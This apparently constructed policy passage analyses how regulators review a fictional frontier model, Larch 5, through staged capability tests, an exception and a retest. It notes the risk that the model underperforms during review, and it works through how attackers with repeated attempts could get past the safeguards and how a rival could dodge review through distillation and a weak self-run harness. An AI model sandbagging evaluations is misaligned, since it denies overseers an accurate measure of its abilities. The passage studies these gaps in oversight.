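| Short tests during training | Hacking has gained 1.4 points halfway through reinforcement learning and 4.1 at the end | The model may already have used tools in training with an ability that nobody has measured |
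| Full review | A gain of 4.3 points overall, within the limit, and 4.1 in hacking, above it | The model underperforms, or gains an ability outside the listed fields |
| Exception | The agency allows use on Larch's own servers, with a 60-day wait before capabilities research | Officials misjudge the safeguards or favour Larch |
| Retest after six months | New tools raise the overall gain to 5.8 points, so the next allowance is 4.2 | Customers have had the stronger system for months |

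The agency bases its exception on the calculation described earlier. With Larch 5's help, 40 percent of simulated attacks succeed, up from 20 percent, but the share of hostile requests that get past the safeguards has fallen from 30 percent to 10, so the product of the two rates has fallen from 6 percent to 4. That is a reasonable argument for releasing the model to customers whose requests Larch can monitor. But an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one request past the new safeguards, and then has the help of a model with which simulated attacks succeed twice as often.

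A rival could also get around the first trigger. Suppose its last reviewed model took 10^25 FLOP, and it distils Larch 5 into a student for 5 × 10^24 FLOP, counting only the student's own training, so the compute ratio is 0.5. If the student gains 7 points and comes within 10 points of the best model, the short test should require a full review, and the overall limit then applies. But the rival runs the short test itself, and if a weak harness shows a gain of only 1.9 points, the student would go unreviewed until the six months are up.
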